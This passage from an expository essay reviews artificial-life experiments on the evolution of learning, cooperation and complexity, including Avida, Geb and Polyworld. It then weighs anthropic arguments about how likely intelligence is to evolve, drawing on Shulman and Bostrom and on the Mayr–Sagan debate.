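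In a second experiment, the two numbers swapped meanings near the end of each trail, so programs had to relearn them. Of 900 populations, 18 evolved some ability to relearn. In 10 of these, programs could relearn as often as the researchers changed the meanings, although their ancestors had met only one swap per trail. They could also cope with entirely new numbers. In the first experiment, meanings never changed during a life, so selection did not preserve relearning, and ancestors that could relearn gave rise to descendants that could learn only once.

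Overall, learning evolved in about 7 percent of populations in the first experiment and 2 percent in the second. It evolved about as often when the team cut each program's memory from 26 numbers to 2, the least that the task requires, so a shortage of storage doesn't explain why it was rare. More likely, learning was rare because error recovery already works so well, longer programs take more time to run, and some of the parts have to arise by chance. Ferguson and Ofria (2023) have since used associative learning, which they describe as a rare yet evolvable trait, as the test case for experiments that replay evolution from earlier points in a lineage.

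### Partners who respond

Unlike a trail, a partner or rival reacts to what a program does. Many biologists think that dealing with others drove the evolution of intelligence in primates, dolphins and some birds. In *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012) tested whether this could happen in principle.

The players meet repeatedly in one of two games. In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 6 points each and two defectors get 2 each. If only one player defects, it gets 7 and its partner gets 1. In the snowdrift game, a player whose partner defects gets 2 points for cooperating but only 1 for defecting, as when somebody has to clear the road. Each player has a small neural network that receives both players' last payoffs and determines its next move. Mutation can add or remove nodes, up to ten that calculate and ten that carry information over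 from earlier rounds. Every node lowers fitness a little, in line with premise 3. A player with no such nodes either always cooperates or always defects.

Each game was run ten times, with 50 players per run, for 50,000 generations. Strategies much like famous ones evolved. Some players copied their partner's last move, some forgave one betrayal but not two, and some "false cooperators" cooperated at first and then defected.

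In each generation, McNally and colleagues measured whether players with more nodes had higher fitness. Selection for larger networks was strongest while cooperation was rising above the level expected from a single round, which is zero in the prisoner's dilemma and 23 percent in the snowdrift game. When some partners reciprocate cooperation and others exploit it, a player gains by telling them apart. Once nearly everybody cooperates, a player that always cooperates does just as well without the extra nodes. Such players spread, defectors begin to exploit them, and the cycle starts again.

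In the snowdrift game, selection also favoured large networks more strongly when responsive players were more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, this held only when cooperation was already common. McNally and colleagues call this a Machiavellian arms race. The term is a little too strong for the data, because they measured the direction of selection at different moments, and networks couldn't grow past 20 nodes in any case. They also note that the system is closed, with only one kind of social decision to make.

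Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, support the general point with a much larger collection of 164 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. When competing within a population, strategies with long memories outperformed many that do well in two-player contests. Some strategies that the team bred to compete in populations evolved handshakes, patterns of moves that let them recognise their own kind and so resist invaders.

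All of this belongs on the memory rung, because the rule a player follows never changes during its life. The selection is harder to classify. The researchers set the payoffs and converted them directly into offspring, as in a task reward. But the value of a memory node depended on the other players, much as the value of a hard function in Avida depended on the parasites.

### Sixty thousand agents and no score

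In every experiment described so far, a formula written by the researchers determined which agents reproduced. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) used no such formula in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*. Their agents reproduce when they have gathered enough resources to make a child, and die when their health runs out. This is survival selection on a far larger scale than in earlier work of this kind, with populations of more than 60,000 on a map of over a million cells.

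Agents need water, biomass and energy. Water flows downhill and collects in seas. Bodies are made of biomass, and its total never changes, so an agent that dies leaves its share on the ground. Energy grows slowly on uneaten biomass. On each step an agent can rest, turn, move, eat, attack or reproduce. Its neural network has between 10,000 and 25,000 parameters, random at first, and a child gets its parent's network with small random changes. The network has no memory and doesn't learn, and selection can't change its size.

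One experiment simulated a beach, with sea on one side and dry land on the other. Every agent could sense its own reserves and the contents of its cell, and some populations also had a compass. In a typical run without a compass, the agents that started on land soon died of thirst, while those in the water multiplied. Occasionally an agent wandered ashore, couldn't find its way back and died, leaving its biomass on land. Over 125,000 steps, almost all the biomass in the world ended up there, so the population starved. The last agent died at around step 185,000.

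When the agents had a compass, the run began the same way, but then some of them started walking inland, eating what the dead had left and returning to the water. Within about 50,000 steps they had cleared the beach, and the population survived to the end of the two-million-step run. Bejjani and colleagues call this behaviour mining, and count it as having evolved when the biomass on land falls at least 10 percent from its peak.

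| Width of the world in cells | Agents at the start | Mining, with compass | Extinct, with compass | Mining, no compass | Extinct, no compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 32,768 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 512 | 8,192 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 256 | 2,048 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 128 | 512 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 64 | 128 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

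There were only four runs for each world size, with and without a compass, and the falls in the largest world were modest, between 11 and 16 percent. But the team repeated the 512 and 128 worlds with 192 further runs. Populations in the 512 world died out at about a twenty-fifth of the rate of those in the 128 world and discovered mining about six times as fast. The compass sped up the discovery of mining about 35-fold.

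It is less clear why size helps. Bejjani and colleagues tested whether a large world behaves like the average of many small ones by comparing 4 large worlds with 64 small ones of the same total area. Mining appeared in every large world but unreliably in the small ones, so averaging isn't the explanation. But a large world might just have more chances to evolve mining. Each large world has the area of sixteen small ones. If mining evolves in half of small worlds, it will almost certainly evolve in at least one of sixteen, and in a connected world of the same area the miners' descendants can spread to the rest. The team gives a version of this explanation too, since a larger population produces more mutations. A larger population also takes longer to die out, which leaves more time for a useful mutation to appear.

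An agent without memory probably makes a round trip by using the amount of water it carries as a cue. It can sense this amount, so a rule such as "walk inland when full, walk towards the sea when thirsty" needs only present input and a compass. This mechanism is a guess, but results from other maps fit it. On an island or an isthmus, where walking straight east or west always leads back to water, agents with a compass evolved mining in all eight runs. Around a lake or beside a channel, where no such rule works everywhere, they evolved mining in five of eight runs and died out in the other three.

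In another set of runs, agents lived in open water and could attack, killing anything in the nine cells in front of them. Some populations could see a patch seven cells wide around them. These populations spent more of their time eating and less moving than blind ones did, and in the largest world they averaged about 63,000 agents, compared with 23,000 for blind populations. In the 128-cell world the advantage was much smaller, and the best blind population did about as well as the sighted ones. Seeing a patch three cells wide was barely better than blindness. A patch nine cells wide was no better than one seven cells wide, perhaps because an agent with no memory can do little about something far away.

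Sighted agents attacked rarely, in about 1.5 percent of their actions, with a kill rate of about 75 percent. In the largest world, blind agents attacked four times as often and made about 24 kills per 100 attacks. Sighted agents may have evolved to hunt by sight, but kills per attack doesn't measure aim alone, because one attack can kill several agents. In the smallest world, blind agents made slightly more kills per attack than sighted ones. The researchers found that blind agents sometimes gathered in dense clusters, where an attack in any direction is likely to hit another agent.

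Survival selection, without any score, produced long-range foraging, probably predation, and a population that rescued itself from an ecological disaster its ancestors had caused. All of this behaviour sits on the fixed-response rung, because the agents' networks could not remember or learn anything, whatever selection favoured. Bejjani and colleagues conclude that ecological pressure in rich environments may be a natural pathway to increasingly intelligent agents, but with these networks their simulation could not test this.

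### Programmable robots, and a game with a reward

In *JaxLife*, Lu, Beukman and colleagues (2024) made nearly the opposite choice. They wanted to evolve agents that build up culture and technology over generations, and they skipped the early stages by giving their agents many abilities at birth. The agents' networks have built-in memory, and the agents can send messages, change the fertility of the land and program robots. The robots use no energy and act several times for each step an agent takes. Reproduction again depends only on gathering enough energy.

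Lu and colleagues proved that the robots can in principle compute anything, by arranging a row of them to carry out a simple rule known to be capable of universal computation. They also designed robots by hand that patrol a line, carry agents about and fertilise large areas. The behaviour that evolved was much simpler. In a run with 128 agents and 32 robots, the agents formed diagonal stripes of fertile ground and travelled along them, while robots moved along the same stripes and helped raise the food supply. Later the stripes collapsed and energy use fell.

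Lu and colleagues call this rudimentary agriculture and tool use. They also report communication, because the agents' actions became more sensitive to incoming messages over time. But an agent can be sensitive to a message that carries no information, and in a run with 256 agents the sensitivity stayed near zero. Lu and colleagues suggest that future work switch off the messages or the robots to see whether the population suffers. They also warn that outcomes vary greatly with the starting conditions. As with Ray's universal instruction set, evolution doesn't necessarily produce everything that the simulated world makes possible.

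OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents, from 2019, are better known for using tools. Bejjani and colleagues explain that a few hiders learned to use objects in their surroundings to evade seekers, and that both sides trained by reinforcement learning, in which software adjusts a network so that actions that led to reward become more likely. No agents were born or died, so they did not evolve under survival selection, although people sometimes cite them as if they had. Hiders and seekers did keep making the game harder for each other, so the result is good evidence that competition can produce complicated behaviour in a simple world. It doesn't show what a population would do without a reward for hiding.

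### How far up the ladder

| Simulation | Selection | Built in | Evolved | Highest rung shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton and Nowlan | Task reward | Learning by trial, recognition of the answer | Genes that shorten the search | Lifetime learning, supplied by the designers |
| Grabowski | Task reward | Instructions for sensing, moving and storing | Use of an earlier sign at later turns | Memory |
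| Pontes and colleagues | Task reward | Instructions for sensing, moving and storing | Reflexes, then learning what a sign means | Lifetime learning |
| McNally and colleagues | Payoffs in a set game | Nodes that mutation can add | Conditional cooperation and deceit | Memory |
| Bejjani and colleagues | Survival | Senses, actions, a network without memory | Mining, foraging by sight, attacks | Fixed response |
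| Lu and colleagues | Survival | Memory, messages, programmable robots | Fertile stripes, simple use of robots | Fixed response, with nothing higher tested |

The most advanced ability that evolved from scratch is learning within a lifetime, which appeared only in its simplest form and in a few percent of populations. None of these agents planned a route or built on what another had discovered. Pontes (2021) hopes that this line of work can lead to the open-ended evolution of cognition "towards general intelligence", but the paper's early demonstration, virtual cyanobacteria that regulate their growth by the daily cycle of light, is far from that goal.

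In the table, memory and learning appear where researchers rewarded a task or set a game, and fixed responses appear where they left agents to survive. This is weak evidence that survival selection produces only reflexes, because one of the two survival worlds ruled out memory by design, and nobody tested how the agents in the other used theirs. On Bejjani and colleagues' beach, the sea also stays on the same side for two million steps, so an inherited direction is always right and agents have no need to learn one. A fairer test would give those agents a memory and move the shoreline every few generations.

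## Why simulated evolution tends to level off

If the shoreline in Bejjani and colleagues' world kept moving back and forth, the population would never stop changing. Inland would be east for some generations and west for others, and the genes for moving in each direction would become more and less common in turn. But after the first few swings, nothing new would have to evolve. So premise 4, that nothing in a simulated world keeps raising the demand on its agents, could be true even of a world that never stops changing.

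### Change, novelty and complexity

Endless novelty doesn't refute the premise either, because new adaptations can keep appearing without becoming more complex. Suppose every host program carries a 20-byte label, and a parasite can infect only hosts whose label it matches. A host with a new label escapes infection until parasites evolve to match it, and then another new label spreads. There are about 10^48 possible labels, so the population need never repeat one. Each new label is an adaptation when it appears, but it is no more complex than the labels before it.

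Open-ended evolution therefore usually means evolution that keeps producing new kinds of adaptation, not just new variants. Some researchers also require that the most complex organisms become more complex. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) notes that there is still no full consensus on a definition. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (Packard, 2019) divides open-ended evolution into several kinds.

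Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and Ofria (2024), in *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System*, tracked all three properties in one evolving population. Their digital cells live on a grid, collect a resource and can stay together in groups, which gets them more of the resource up to a group size of 12. The team evolved 40 populations and followed one with an unusual body shape through 101 rounds, each taking three hours of computing. To measure complexity, they disabled instructions one at a time in each round's most common genome and had the altered versions compete against the original. They defined complexity as the number of instructions whose loss affected the outcome.

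Ten body forms appeared over the run. Complexity peaked at 48 instructions around round 39, then levelled out and fell, although the genome eventually grew to about 1,500 instructions. Part of the fall may come from the test, since later genomes ran more slowly and their races covered fewer steps. When one of the late forms appeared, complexity dropped from more than 30 instructions to fewer than ten. Yet one specimen of that form, which was unlike most of its ancestors, beat the previous round's population in every setting the team tried.

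### Counting what persists

A test of premise 4 has to separate adaptation from mere turnover. Mark Bedau and Norman Packard's method gives each genotype a counter that goes up by one in every time step in which the genotype exists. If three genotypes are present and have lasted 50, 30 and 10 steps, the diversity is 3, the total activity is 90 and the mean activity is 30.

A genotype can also last a long time by luck. To account for this, Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, ran a "neutral shadow" beside each simulation. The shadow had the same mutation rate, and whenever an agent in the real run reproduced or died, a randomly chosen agent in the shadow did the same. Genotypes in the shadow could persist only by chance, so the researchers subtracted the shadow's activity from the real run's. They also used the comparison to set a threshold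 age, above which a genotype is more likely to come from the real run than from the shadow. "New activity" measures the genotypes that are just crossing this threshold.

They then sorted evolving systems into three classes:

| Adaptive activity | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Where they found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Bounded | Zero | Zero | All neutral shadows, and Echo at some settings |
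| Bounded | Bounded | Positive | Bounded | Echo at intermediate settings |
| Unbounded | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded | The fossil record since the Cambrian |

Total activity is diversity times mean activity, so in the last class it grows because the variety of living things grows. A quantity is "unbounded" here if its highest value so far, divided by the time elapsed, does not shrink towards zero, so a diversity that grew forever as the square root of time would count as bounded.

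Echo, designed by John Holland, seemed a promising candidate for the unbounded class. Its agents are strings of letters, and they collect those same letters as resources. Whether two agents fight, trade or mate depends on whether parts of their strings match, and an agent reproduces once it has enough letters to copy itself. An agent's success therefore depends largely on the other agents. Bedau and colleagues varied the mutation rate, the chance of interaction and the tax on agents for staying alive, each over its whole workable range, but diversity always stayed bounded. According to *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics*, Tierra didn't reach the unbounded class either.

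For the fossil record, Bedau and colleagues used one list of 7,111 families from all kingdoms of life and another of 3,358 families of marine animals. In both, diversity rose over the long run despite the mass extinctions. But the comparison with the simulations is less even than it looks. The Earth has no neutral shadow, so they instead argue that a badly adapted family would probably die out before leaving a fossil. Recent fossils are also easier to find than old ones, which exaggerates the rise. And the Echo runs they describe had only one site, so it isn't very surprising that the Earth did better.

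### A system that passed

In 2001, Alastair Channon reported that a simulated world called Geb was the first autonomous artificial system to pass the test for unbounded activity. Geb's agents move around a flat grid, and neural networks grown from their genes control when they interact. Nobody scores the agents, and selection comes almost entirely from what other agents do. They evolved to follow, fight, flee from and mimic one another.

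After Geb passed the test, Channon found two weaknesses in it. In his stricter version, the shadow is reset to an exact copy of the real population after every snapshot, so that the two can't drift far apart, and the subtraction is done gene by gene. Geb passed this version too. Two other researchers, Stout and Spector, tried to get plainly unlifelike systems through the test, and concluded that the gene-by-gene subtraction was especially important for keeping them out.

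But passing doesn't show that the agents become more complex. Channon's *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb* (2019) measures an agent's complexity as the number of different genes that help build its brain, and records the highest value in the population. Channon varied the length of the world from 10 to 80 cells, allowing 100 to 6,400 agents, and the maximum number of neurons from 20 to 160. He ran each combination 20 times, with running times in years.

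Enlarging only the world raised maximum complexity for a while and then stopped helping, and so did raising only the neuron limit. When Channon increased both together, complexity kept rising over the whole range. The results fit a smoothed version of

*C* = *a* + *b* × min(log *L*, log *N*),

where *L* is the length of the world, *N* is the neuron limit, and *a* and *b* are constants. The smaller of the two logarithms sets the limit. This also rules out two dull explanations. If complexity rose only because a larger population has more chances to contain an extreme individual, enlarging the world alone would have been enough. If it rose only because bigger brains leave room for useless genes, raising the neuron limit alone would have been enough.

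Logarithmic growth makes it hard to evolve a mind this way. If doubling both limits adds two genes, adding 20 genes takes ten doublings, which means a world a thousand times as long, with room for a million times as many agents. Channon thinks this rate of growth could still produce more complex behaviour than any artificial life system has shown, but that anything comparable to nature would almost certainly need faster growth.

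Critics have also questioned what the test measures. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) points out that activity statistics don't show whether new traits build on earlier ones. The race between labels, for instance, could produce new activity forever. Bedau and colleagues note that the researcher also has to decide in advance what to count. If single cells began to form bodies, a count of cell types would pick up the change only indirectly. Geb is the best-scoring artificial system, with unbounded activity and slowly scaling complexity. However, *Biomaker CA* (2023) objects that Geb's environment is so simple that it is hard to see how to extend it to more interesting ones. Channon concedes that it is difficult to observe what Geb's agents are doing beyond the few behaviours already listed.

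### Passive and driven trends

Channon's measure tracks the complexity of the most complex agent, which can rise even if selection doesn't favour complexity in general. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued, much as Ray did, that this happened on Earth, where life began near the lower limit of complexity and could only spread upward.

A small calculation shows how far complexity can rise without selection. It starts with 1,000 lineages at complexity level 1. At each step, every lineage moves up or down one level with equal probability, except that a lineage at level 1 stays there instead of moving down. After 100 steps, level 1 is still the most common, with 8 percent of the lineages, but the average has risen to 8.5 and the most complex lineage is probably around level 34.

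The biologist Dan McShea calls such a trend passive. In a driven trend, change favours greater complexity throughout the range. If 60 percent of the steps go up instead of half, the average after 100 steps is about 23, and only about one lineage in 500 is still at the bottom. One test is therefore whether the minimum rises. Another compares ancestors with their descendants. *Evolutionary Trends* explains that the ancestor must be of intermediate complexity, because the descendants of a very simple one will probably be more complex under either kind of trend.

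Miconi (2008), in *Evolution and Complexity*, reviews the evidence and concludes that the trend in complexity on Earth has been passive. This means that selection can push each lineage strongly towards more or less complexity, but these pushes don't mostly point the same way. Bacteria are still the dominant form of life by most measures, and many lineages have become simpler. In dogs and Tasmanian devils, tumour cells have even become infectious single-celled parasites, which reverses the evolution of many-celled bodies.

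A passive trend doesn't need a rising demand, which is a problem for the argument for the simple outcome. Even if premise 4 is true, the most complex agents could keep becoming more complex as long as selection doesn't keep eliminating them. Miconi observes that in computers it apparently does, since artificial evolution seems strongly biased against continued growth in complexity. For complexity to grow, he argues, the most complex forms must have more possible steps to successful forms of equal or greater complexity than to forms that would displace them. A single very efficient simple competitor can reverse that balance.

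### Polyworld without selection

Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns (2011), in *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity*, measured the bias directly. They ran Polyworld, Yaeger's world of foraging agents with evolving brains, and recorded every birth and death. They then reran it from the same start, with births and deaths at the same moments but with parents and victims chosen at random. They made ten pairs of runs, each run lasting 30,000 time steps, or about 400 generations.

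Their measure of neural complexity is high when neurons depend on one another without all doing the same thing. In the simplified form they used, it is

*C* = *H*(*X*) − Σ *H*(*x*ᵢ | *X* − *x*ᵢ).

Here *H*(*X*) is the entropy of the whole network, which measures how varied its activity is, and each term in the sum is the uncertainty left about one neuron given the states of all the others. If three neurons are each active half the time and fire independently, the entropy is 3 bits, but each neuron adds 1 bit to the sum, so *C* is 0. If they always fire together, *C* is 1. If two fire independently and the third fires only when exactly one of those two does, *C* is 2.

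For about the first 4,000 steps, complexity rose faster with selection than without it. The founding agents couldn't sustain their numbers, so their descendants had to improve or die out. Then complexity under selection levelled off. In the runs without selection it went on drifting upward, overtook the selected populations by about step 7,000 and stayed higher to the end, with a mean of about 0.33 against 0.275. (It levelled off too, once the genes were thoroughly scrambled.)

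Yaeger and colleagues argue that complexity levelled off because the selected populations had found a solution that was good enough. Selection had first driven complexity up. Once brains worked well enough, most changes did harm, so selection removed them and held complexity below the level that random drift would have reached. In three of the ten runs, though, complexity rose again after step 20,000, apparently because better behaviour had evolved. The other seven might have done the same with more time.

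The team also selected for *C* itself. The average *C* rose to about 0.9, but the agents mostly spun around, which would have helped them little under natural selection. A high *C* is therefore not the same as intelligence.

### What stops the rise

A population levels off at whichever limit it reaches first. In Geb, removing one of two limits helped only briefly, because the population soon reached the other. A remedy that fails in one simulated world may therefore still be one of the changes needed in another.

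Polyworld is the clearest case of an environment where survival stopped requiring more complex brains. When the researchers selected for complexity, brains with the same limits on their structure became three times as complex, so the genetic encoding wasn't holding them back. Yaeger and colleagues expected richer surroundings and more niches to increase complexity. Later Polyworld experiments support them, because trends towards more effective information processing in the agents' brains grew stronger as conditions became harder. Other researchers let tasks evolve along with the agents, so that the tasks get harder as the agents improve, but the population is then solving problems for a task reward.

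Another remedy is to let agents change their own environment, and so create new niches for one another. In *Genesis*, Sharma (2026) tried this in a world with no fitness function. Evolution stayed active in 7 of 12 initial runs, but the complexity of the agents always levelled off between 140 and 155 on a scale based on how hard their traits are to compress. Sharma then gave agents the ability to release a long-lasting chemical. In ten runs the chemical accumulated, while in ten control runs releasing it carried a penalty but added no chemical to the environment. After 50,000 generations, the complexity of the agents' actions was the same in both groups.

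The runs support a weaker claim than Sharma's conclusion that changing the environment is not enough to exceed the ceiling. The agents' behaviour never responded to the chemical, so no new niche opened. The reported complexity of their traits was also zero in both groups. If that figure is a level and not a rate of change, these runs never reached the ceiling they were meant to exceed. The rules of the world might also explain the ceiling, because an agent's upkeep includes a term that grows with genome length to the power 1.5. Doubling the genome multiplies that term by 2.8.

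Some systems level off because they reach the limit of what their encoding can express. In the Avida experiments, EQU was the hardest function on the list. *Hash Chemistry* (Horiguchi and Sayama, 2026) describes a family of models that remove this limit. In the most recent, patterns of coloured cells compete on a grid, and the pattern with the higher score copies itself over the loser. The scores come from a hash function, which turns any input into an arbitrary but repeatable number. With 1,000 colours there are 1,000 one-cell patterns but a million ordered pairs, and the best score in a larger set of random scores is usually higher. Bigger patterns can therefore keep winning, and the patterns did keep growing.

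This growth shows that an encoding with no upper limit can matter, but the score is unrelated to what a pattern does. In a much larger world, the patterns sometimes grew out of control. The system picks competitors by choosing random occupied cells, so a pattern of 50 cells competes 50 times as often as a single cell. Larger patterns therefore get more chances to copy themselves, which leads to even larger patterns.

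Having too few agents can also limit evolution, as the results from Geb and the larger worlds of Bejjani and colleagues suggest. A different kind of evidence comes from Flow-Lenia, a cellular automaton (a grid in which every cell follows local rules) with a fixed amount of matter flowing through it. The matter carries some of the rules that govern its own movement, so patterns with different rules can meet and compete. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (Michel, Cvjetko and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of deciding which rules survive when two streams of matter merge. Averaging the rules produced almost no evolutionary activity, while favouring rules suited to the local surroundings produced the most. Even then, most of the increase came within the first 10,000 of 500,000 steps.

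The team then used a search program that generates its own varied goals to find different kinds of Flow-Lenia worlds. It reached 576 regions of the space of outcomes, compared with 205 for random search. Some worlds contained tight colonies, and in others large patterns seemed to feed on smaller ones. Michel and colleagues reran 40 of the worlds at six sizes and for seven lengths of time. Larger worlds contained structures bigger than an entire original world, though these may have been temporary. Larger worlds also produced more variety in total, but with diminishing returns. At the longest running time, the largest worlds had 36 times the area of the smallest but only about four times as many distinct sets of rules (182 against 47 on average). Activity per unit of matter and time generally fell as worlds got larger and ran longer.

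Weak arms races are harder to diagnose. Miconi points out that a simple opponent often beats a complex one by exploiting a single weakness. Rivals can also cycle through the same strategies, or reach a stalemate in which neither gains by changing. In Moreno and colleagues' world, the rules kept a second, unrelated strain alive, and it clearly affected selection. In four rounds, the main strain beat its own predecessors when the second strain was present but lost to them when it was absent. The main strain's complexity still levelled off, as did that of the Avida hosts that evolved with parasites.

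Horiguchi and Sayama's experiments suggest one reason rivalry alone may not be enough. When the outcome of every contest depended on the particular pair of patterns, no pattern had a general advantage, and the patterns stayed small. When about 40 percent of contests worked this way, the population explored the most kinds of pattern. Limiting contests to nearby rivals helped patterns grow. So an arms race may need some advantages that hold against most opponents, and enough upsets to stop one winner from taking over.

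### More variety or more cognition

These remedies have mostly produced more variety, larger structures or longer activity. Hash Chemistry's patterns neither sense nor act, and nobody has tested whether anything in Flow-Lenia can remember or learn. Geb's agents do respond to one another, but fleeing and following can both be fixed responses. Counting the genes that build an agent's brain doesn't show what the brain can do.

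Polyworld comes closest to showing a gain in cognition. Yaeger (2010) reports that neural complexity grew during the same periods in which the agents' behaviour became better adapted. In earlier runs, inherited learning rates rose along with complexity, which suggests selection favoured learning, at least until the agents were good enough. But a faster-changing brain doesn't necessarily learn anything useful. To find out whether it does, someone would have to switch off learning in the evolved agents and see whether they forage worse.

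## What the evolution of human intelligence does and does not show

No simulated population has come close to human-level intelligence, but evolution on Earth has produced it at least once. Anyone who expects simulated evolution to produce only simple copiers has to explain why the human example doesn't prove them wrong. The usual explanation is Premise 5, which says that human intelligence was a rare outcome of evolution on Earth, so it does not show what to expect elsewhere.

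Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sets out the argument that premise 5 has to block. Evolution produced human-level intelligence. If evolution could do that, then people can produce human-level artificial intelligence within centuries. So they will, unless something like a disaster or a decision to stop prevents it. Chalmers supports the second step by arguing that evolution has no foresight, so people, who have some, should get there much faster. Artificial evolution is one of the routes Chalmers lists, along with brain emulation, direct programming and machine learning.

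Human evolution shows that unguided mutation and selection can produce human-level intelligence. Anyone who thinks that unguided evolution in a simulation must always stop below that level would need to name something in biology that a computer can't reproduce.

The evolution of human intelligence doesn't prove that the same process would usually succeed. Chalmers mentions that evolution might have needed "an enormous amount of luck" as one of several objections to the argument, but for someone planning a simulation it is the main one. If one simulated world in ten produces intelligence, an experimenter can run a few dozen, but if only one in a trillion does, the experimenter needs about a trillion times the computing power required for a single world.

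### Observers only see the successes

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) compares two extreme possibilities. In one, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the first nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life end up with human-level intelligence. In the other, workable designs are so rare that only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces intelligence at that level. Either way, every civilisation that looks into its past will find that evolution produced it, so this finding doesn't show how likely evolution was to produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect.

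Philosophers disagree about how we should reason from our own existence, and whether it is evidence at all depends on the answer. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main rules with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You know all this, find yourself in one of the first ten rooms, and have to judge how the coin landed.

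Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were randomly selected from all the observers who actually exist. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, everybody is in the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, only one person in a hundred is. Finding yourself in one of those rooms therefore makes heads 100 times as likely as tails.

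Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is also evidence for a world with many observers. You then start out thinking tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. Learning your room number cancels this exactly, leaving even odds.

Applied to evolution, the Self-Indication Assumption favours the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily by a factor of about 10^1000, because that hypothesis implies that many times more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom note that even if all the biological evidence favoured the hypothesis that intelligence is hard to evolve by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepts this rule should happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it evolves easily. This extraordinary confidence would rest on almost no biology. Another strange result is that anyone who gives even the slightest initial probability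 to a world with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. The rule also doesn't simply favour the easiest possible evolution, since if minds evolved very quickly, fewer observers would find themselves on a planet as old as ours.

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, if we treat ourselves as a random sample of evolved intelligent beings, our existence is no evidence of how easily intelligence evolves. The same goes for anything our ancestors had to evolve on the way to us. But we can learn from traits that weren't necessary for us to exist. Suppose you think it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1 percent or on all of the planets with observers. Humans could have existed without bats, so finding echolocation on Earth makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first.

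So premise 5 is wrong under one rule and partly right under the other. Since neither rule is firmly established, the rest of this section uses the one less favourable to the evolution of minds.

### What Mayr and Sagan disagreed about

Mayr and Sagan (1996), in *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan*, argued about the odds without any such rules. Their exchange, first published in a newsletter in 1995, was about whether it makes sense to listen for signals from other civilisations.

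The biologist Mayr pointed out that useful traits such as eyes have evolved scores of times, while high intelligence has evolved once, in one of perhaps 50 billion species. He could think of only two explanations. One is that selection doesn't favour high intelligence, since millions of species do well without it. The other is that high intelligence is extraordinarily hard to acquire, partly because brains need so much energy. The first explanation is roughly premise 3, and the second resembles the part of premise 2 about what evolution can find.

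Sagan, the astronomer, replied that the search was for any creatures that could do what humans do, such as build a radio telescope, and not for humans themselves. Many evolutionary routes might lead to such a creature, and even if each were unlikely, their combined probability could be substantial. He also thought that smart creatures do better than stupid ones, other things being equal, and that fossils show a general trend towards intelligence. Mayr answered that bacteria, fungi and plants refute this, and his argument seems stronger on that point. Other things are rarely equal, as the guppies with large brains and fewer offspring showed, and the trend could result merely from the spread away from a lower limit that Gould described.

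Sagan had a better answer to Mayr's point that only one of Earth's 50 billion species became intelligent. He argued that if we can extrapolate from Earth, we should expect other planets to have enormous numbers of species too, and at least one of those species to become intelligent eventually. If we can't, then we can't apply Mayr's figure to other planets either.

In a lottery with 50 billion tickets and a guaranteed winner, each ticket has almost no chance of winning, but every draw produces a winner. Mayr counted how few species became intelligent, whereas someone running a simulation wants to know how likely it is that at least one species in the whole run will.

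Human-level intelligence is certainly rare among species, but nobody knows how rare it is among planets. We can't estimate this from Mayr's number, because nobody could have done the count on a planet where the answer was zero. The true chance that a species founds a civilisation might be a trillion times smaller than 1 in 50 billion, and Mayr would still have counted one. If we did take the number at face value, it would favour Sagan, because a planet with 50 billion species, each with an independent 1 in 50 billion chance, would have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one civilisation.

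### Crows, octopuses and elephants

Animals outside our own line of descent are better evidence, because people would exist to ask the question even if crows were not clever. Shulman and Bostrom review several such cases. The rungs in the last column come from applying the ladder's tests to the abilities they describe and to the tool-making Sagan mentions in apes.

| Animals | Last ancestor shared with humans | Abilities | Highest rung they support |
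|---|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | At least 560 million years ago | Learning, memory, visual communication, tool use | Lifetime learning |
| Crows and ravens | About 300 million years ago | Making tools, passing on ways of using them, hiding food deceptively | Lifetime learning, probably planning |
| Elephants | About 100 million years ago | Tool use, a sense of number, recognising themselves in mirrors | Lifetime learning, perhaps planning |
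| Chimpanzees and bonobos | 5 or 6 million years ago | Making tools for later use | Planning |

The ancestor we share with octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Large, complex brains must therefore have evolved separately in octopuses and in vertebrates. (Mayr, who found some intelligence only in warm-blooded animals, allowed octopuses and their relatives as a doubtful case.)

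The best-known evidence for planning in birds comes from a crow named Betty, who without training bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. That comes close to the ladder's test for planning, which is a good solution at the first attempt. But a crow with an inherited habit of bending sticks might do the same without planning. Crows also pass on ways of using tools, but that alone isn't cumulative culture.

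Simple learning is weaker evidence than it looks because it may be older than all of these branches. Even animals with a loose net of nerves and no brain can learn a little. If the wormlike ancestor could already learn, learning in octopuses and crows counts as one origin, and only the more elaborate abilities built on it count as separate origins.

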